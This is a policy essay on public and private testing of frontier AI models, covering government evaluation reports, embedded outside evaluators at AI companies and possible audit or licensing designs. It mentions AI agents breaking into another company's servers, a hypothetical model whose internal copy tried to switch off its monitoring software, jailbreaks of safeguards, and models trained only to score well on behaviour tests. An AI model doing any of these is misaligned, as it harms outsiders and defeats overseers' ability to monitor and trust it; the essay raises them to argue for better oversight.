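### What the public AI reports have changed

No study shows how CAISI's reports affect buyers, as one does for crash-test awards. In a letter published by his office, Senator Ted Budd argued that the DeepSeek findings help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, but he didn't name a business that had done so. In November 2026, more than a year after CAISI's first DeepSeek report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report finding that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy. The report attributed this to their cost, ease of customisation and near-frontier performance.

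That suggests CAISI's warnings did not deter many companies, although even more might have used the models without the warnings. Some of CAISI's findings may have encouraged companies to use a model, such as the low costs it reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Researchers could study this by comparing how downloads of open-weight models change after a CAISI report with how downloads of similar, untested models change over the same period.

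The federal government has made one large decision about a developer whose models CAISI had tested. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced a ban on DeepSeek's technology in all federal civilian agencies' computer systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that the order dated from late July.

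CAISI's tests may have added to officials' distrust, but they are not an obvious cause of the ban. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that the department's reasons included servers in China and the risk that the Chinese government could get sensitive data. CAISI had mostly measured what the models could do and how easily people could misuse or hijack them, which doesn't show where a user's data goes. China's criticism, described in ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026), was a response to the ban and not to CAISI's reports.

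There is also no good evidence that a Chinese developer has changed a model because of a published CAISI or AISI result. Such an effect would be hard to detect, because developers release new versions every few months and may have already planned the changes.

Outside researchers have used the reports a little. Anthropic's staff, for example, cited CAISI's ranking of GLM-5.3 when they published their own tests of the model. But nobody could do for AI what Turner and colleagues did for antidepressants, because that required a full list of trials, including the failed ones. CAISI has left many of its evaluations unpublished, so outsiders can't work out what share of them found a serious problem.

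The clearest effect in Congress so far is that members such as Budd and Khanna have asked for more reports. The House report on Chinese models overlaps with CAISI's tests, but that doesn't show the tests prompted it. There is also no good evidence that a particular result led to any of the bills on compulsory testing.

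## Which arrangements could work for frontier AI

The case for copying car and drug testing is an argument by analogy, and it has five premises.

1. A government tester can obtain the AI models that matter.
2. It can measure something relevant to the harm people fear.
3. It can publish the results without helping criminals.
4. It can publish them while people still use the model.
5. It can keep publishing when the results annoy politicians.

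If all five premises are true, public testing could do for AI what it did for cars and drugs. But AI differs enough from both that every premise is in some doubt.

### Models that stay inside the company

Anyone can download an open-weight model or pay to use a closed one after its release, but developers use their best models internally first. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, explain why some models may never be released. A company can use a new model to automate the work of its AI researchers, who are its scarcest and most valuable staff. A leading company could then extend its lead, and might prefer not to share that advantage with customers and rivals.

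Internal models can also harm outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in earlier access, but its point about timing looks right.

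NHTSA loses little by waiting until a car is on sale to test it, because a prototype on a private track endangers few people. Drugs are a better comparison for frontier AI, because the FDA's oversight begins with the first tests on people, usually years before any sale. An AI law could apply from the time a developer starts using a model internally. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed American and European legal texts and found that the word "deploy" could usually be read to cover internal use. But a possible reading is a weak basis for demanding a model from its developer, so a new law should mention internal use explicitly.

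Because there are few frontier AI developers, a single refusal leaves a large gap in a tester's coverage, but the industry is also easier to cover. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave the non-profit access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also described how they used and monitored AI internally. A tester can therefore get access to the most important models if developers are willing. However, the four companies also decided which of their private information METR could disclose.

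### No accident record to check the scores against

Kahane could compare crash-test results with deaths, but a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose developers have released 50 frontier models and none has caused a catastrophe. If each model had the same independent chance p of causing one, the probability of that record would be (1 − p)⁵⁰. Even if p were 5.8%, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no catastrophe. So 50 releases without a catastrophe can't rule out a level of risk that nobody would accept in a car or a drug.

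Better tests may not solve this soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Developers publish models' scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

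However, the premise only requires relevant measurements, and testers have some. A model's success at building working cyberattacks is clearly relevant to cybercrime, even if nobody can convert the score into a number of victims. Testers should report results like this rather than an overall safety rating, which would go far beyond the evidence.

Governments could also start collecting the missing records. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends a system for reporting harm from AI models after release. If companies reported each time an outsider hijacked one of their AI agents, researchers could check whether models that scored poorly on hijacking tests were hijacked more often. They would also need to know how much people used each model, because a popular model would appear in more reports. Such reporting could work for common harms within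 a few years, but it would not help with epidemics.

### Scores that could guide a criminal

Even if a tester leaves attack instructions out of its report, the report can help criminals a little by showing which model is best at attacks. For cyberattacks this harm is minor, because a competent hacker can compare several models in an afternoon without the report. A hospital choosing software has less time and skill to do the same.

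The worry that published results could help attackers is more serious for biology. Few people could safely test for themselves which model helps most with a virus, so a would-be attacker would learn something new from a detailed ranking. For those tests, a government could publish whether a model passed a danger threshold and how well its safeguards held, but not exact scores.

### Weeks instead of years

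A report is most useful while the model it covers is the developer's newest. If the report appears T days after release and the next model appears after L days, the public has the report for this share of that period:

1 − T/L.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 31 days after the model's release, and had already assessed GLM-5.3 by day 93. The GLM-5.2 assessment was therefore available for less than two-thirds of the time before the newer model replaced it. For a model replaced after six weeks, the same 31-day delay would reduce that share to 26%. A car that is sold for five years and rated after six months has a rating for 90% of its time on sale.

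Closed models also change quickly. METR's four assessments of successive OpenAI releases in 2025, from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, came an average of 88 days apart, according to the dates in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

Old models can stay in use after new ones arrive, so the problem is less severe than the formula suggests. People can keep running open weights for years, and a business may stay with a version that works. But a developer can change a closed model's filters without changing the model's name. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some findings may become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest stating the conditions under which each finding holds and letting the finding lapse when those conditions change. For example, a tester could withdraw a safeguard score once the developer replaced the filter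 that was tested.

Some findings, such as whether a company monitors its internal agents, concern the company more than the model. These findings change more slowly, and METR designed its Frontier Risk Report to be repeated at intervals instead of after each release.

### A government that promotes and buys AI

The premise about political pressure is the weakest for CAISI in its current form. Officials want American AI to beat Chinese AI, and no law requires CAISI to publish results that might hinder that goal.

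The government is also a large customer for AI. Its officials may not want the public to know that a model they rely on did badly, or they may want a bad result for a company they are quarrelling with. Fixing the test method in advance gives some protection against both, and so would a duty to publish like the Pentagon test office's.

A government could also refuse to buy an AI model unless the developer agreed to testing and to publication of the results, much as face-recognition companies do before they enter NIST's tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend making outside audits part of government purchasing, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. A developer with plenty of other customers could still decline.

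Even if all five premises were true, someone would still have to act on the results. Drivers who choose a safer car protect themselves, but a company that chooses a model with weak safeguards against biological misuse mainly endangers other people. Customers therefore have reason to care about hijacking scores, because hijacking affects their own data, but they might ignore the results about weapons. The FDA's review documents are a better precedent for the weapons results, because they were useful to researchers and insurers even though few patients read them.

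### Three designs

A government could combine the methods of existing testers in at least three ways.

| | Buy and publish | Published review | Secret test with public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester's work | Tests models anyone can download or buy | Judges the developer's own safety evidence | Tests unreleased models on classified tasks |
| Legal power | Duty to publish, and protection from account bans | Power to demand complete evidence, and duty to publish | Access before release, and duty to publish a summary |
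| Staff | About 15 people | A few specialists per review | Testers with security clearances |
| Time | About a month | Two to three months | Up to 30 days before release |
| Likeliest failure | Underrates the model's abilities | Misses what the developer left out | Summary tells the public almost nothing |

**Buy and publish** would extend what CAISI already does with Chinese open-weight models to every important model on sale. CAISI's evaluations cost at most $375,000 each on average, so evaluating 20 models a year would cost at most $7.5 million. If half of that went to computing and each employee cost $250,000 a year, the rest would pay for 15 people. These are rough guesses, but the total is close to what NHTSA has been spending on crash ratings.

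Testing without the developer's help seems easier with open weights, even for a private organisation. METR lists its 2025 assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models as done without company involvement, and its assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships. A government tester using closed models as an ordinary customer would face refusals and might have its account banned.

**A published review** would work like the FDA's, except that the agency couldn't refuse approval. The developer would submit all its safety evidence, favourable or not, and the agency would publish its judgement by a fixed deadline. METR does a private version of this when it reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. METR (2026) published one review in May, about three months after the report it covered. It accepted Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated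 research was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the report, including METR's own tests. It concluded that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the company's original evidence.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers learn more from disagreements like this one than from another benchmark score, but a reviewer can't judge a test that the developer never ran.

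**A secret test with a public summary** would build on the classified testing that Trump ordered in June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch the agency's mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on AI developers for money. But they depend on the government, and its agencies would still make the final decision.

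The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to a model. Neither change would make any test results public, so Congress would still have to require the summary.

Keeping the tasks secret doesn't guarantee a better measurement. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market with six AI developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of customers. When the researchers kept the benchmark questions and scoring weights secret, scores matched customers' satisfaction more closely on most benchmarks but less closely on a few. The simulation covered satisfaction, not danger, and the researchers treat it as a source of ideas to test.

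### One release under each design

In a hypothetical case, an American company starts using a closed model called Kestrel internally on 1 March, releases it on 1 May and replaces it on 1 August. Kestrel is very good at building cyberattacks. An expert can get past its safeguards in two hours. In March, a copy working inside the company tried to switch off the software that monitored it.

Under buy and publish, the tester starts on 1 May and reports on 1 June, so the public has the result for two months before Kestrel is replaced. The tester finds the weak safeguards, because any customer could find them. The cyberattack score it reports is too low, because Kestrel refused some of the tasks. The tester learns nothing about what happened in March.

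With a published review, the developer hands over its evidence on 1 May and the agency takes 80 days, so the report appears on 20 July, 12 days before the replacement. The report describes the March incident and explains why the agency doubts the developer's account of it. It doesn't mention the two-hour jailbreak, because the developer's testers never found it. If the law had made the developer file when internal use began, the report could have appeared on 20 May.

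If the test is secret, the government gets Kestrel on 1 April with its safeguards switched off and measures its full ability. Testers also find the jailbreak, and the company fixes it before launch. A good public summary would report on 1 May that Kestrel had crossed the danger threshold for cyberattacks and that the company had fixed one serious weakness. Officials eager for the launch might say only that the government had completed its evaluation.

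The secret test does the most to protect Kestrel's early users, and the public learns what happened in March only through the review. Buy and publish is still the best place to start, because it requires the least from developers and Congress. It would also show whether the government was willing to publish bad results for an American product.

### Private evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outsiders examine evidence that governments can't demand. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "employee-like" access for a team of outside evaluators, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise that month. Both companies have signed a White House accord committing them to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

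Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started work. The company said it couldn't publish all its safety evidence because some would help criminals and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators could instead see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

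These terms are better than the old ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review, a condition METR had agreed to before the October announcement. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first big report with deeper access, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.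 Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced work with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo and Transluce have published more about their terms.

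| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine human control | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential material | OpenAI may request them for non-public material |
| Other limit on publishing | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof for what employees say | Can't publish results about models used only internally |

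Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI. Under the publication terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is equally open about the pilot's limits. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because seeing those models is one of the main reasons to work inside a company. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests for access the company turned down.

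Many safety researchers were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not fulfil Altman's promise.

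*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a dangerous flaw, as long as it has a limit.

A more basic criticism applies to both companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR had too few staff, was socially too close to the people it would examine and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs the companies' permission to carry them out. Anthropic could end METR's access after a bad report, which a bank can't do to its government supervisor.

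### Turning private checks into a public system

Brundage and colleagues want to make such private checks routine. Under their plan, auditors would examine a whole company, including its security and its internal use of AI, and use a four-level scale to state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. The lowest level matches the best current practice. At the next level, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's own statements. At the top level, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how.

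The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants of companies listed on American stock exchanges. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. To stop developers from seeking out lenient auditors, the plan includes standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. Some of the people who wrote it work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they know auditing well and would also benefit from more of it.

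The public would learn less from these audits than from an FDA review. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, while everyone else might get a summary or a redacted version.

The California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in 2024, puts more weight on public information. Under its principle of "trust but verify", developers would publish more about their safety practices and pre-release tests, and outsiders would check their claims. The report recommends protection for whistleblowers and a legal "safe harbor" for outsiders who test models in good faith. The safe harbor would directly help a buy-and-publish programme. The report doesn't endorse a particular bill or specify who would do the testing.

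### Objections to a drug-style regulator

A stronger alternative is to ban the release of a frontier model until an agency approves it. The appeal is that a company that withholds evidence can't sell its product, as the FDA's experience shows. But several features of AI make approval harder to justify than testing.

The most obvious problem is time. Many frontier models are superseded in less time than a standard drug review takes. A 30-day limit on reviews would solve that but might lead to rushed approvals, as the FDA's deadlines may have done.

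The FDA also judges a drug for a particular use, against an outcome chosen in advance. A general-purpose model has countless uses, and there is no agreed outcome to measure for loss of control. Cotra worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, because companies don't yet make standard claims that anyone could cleanly check. An approval would then rest mostly on officials' opinions. Cotra proposes making the evidence public so that researchers can develop standards, which is a good argument for publishing reviews before introducing licences.

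Governments may also have too few skilled staff. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for technical skill and speed. AISI's work shows that a well-funded government body can recruit capable testers, but a licensing agency would need enough of them to decide every case on time.

Licensing can also be misused politically, because an official who can refuse a licence can use that power to punish a company for unrelated reasons. But the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models in 2026 without a licensing law, so informal pressure carries the same danger, and the company has fewer protections against it.

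A licence that applied only to public release could encourage developers to keep their most capable models for internal use, where outsiders would see even less of them. Congress could avoid this by giving an agency the FDA's power to demand evidence and its duty to publish reviews, but not its power to block sales. The power and the duty would both apply as soon as a developer began using a model internally. Developers that withheld evidence would face fines, as they already do under the EU's AI Act.
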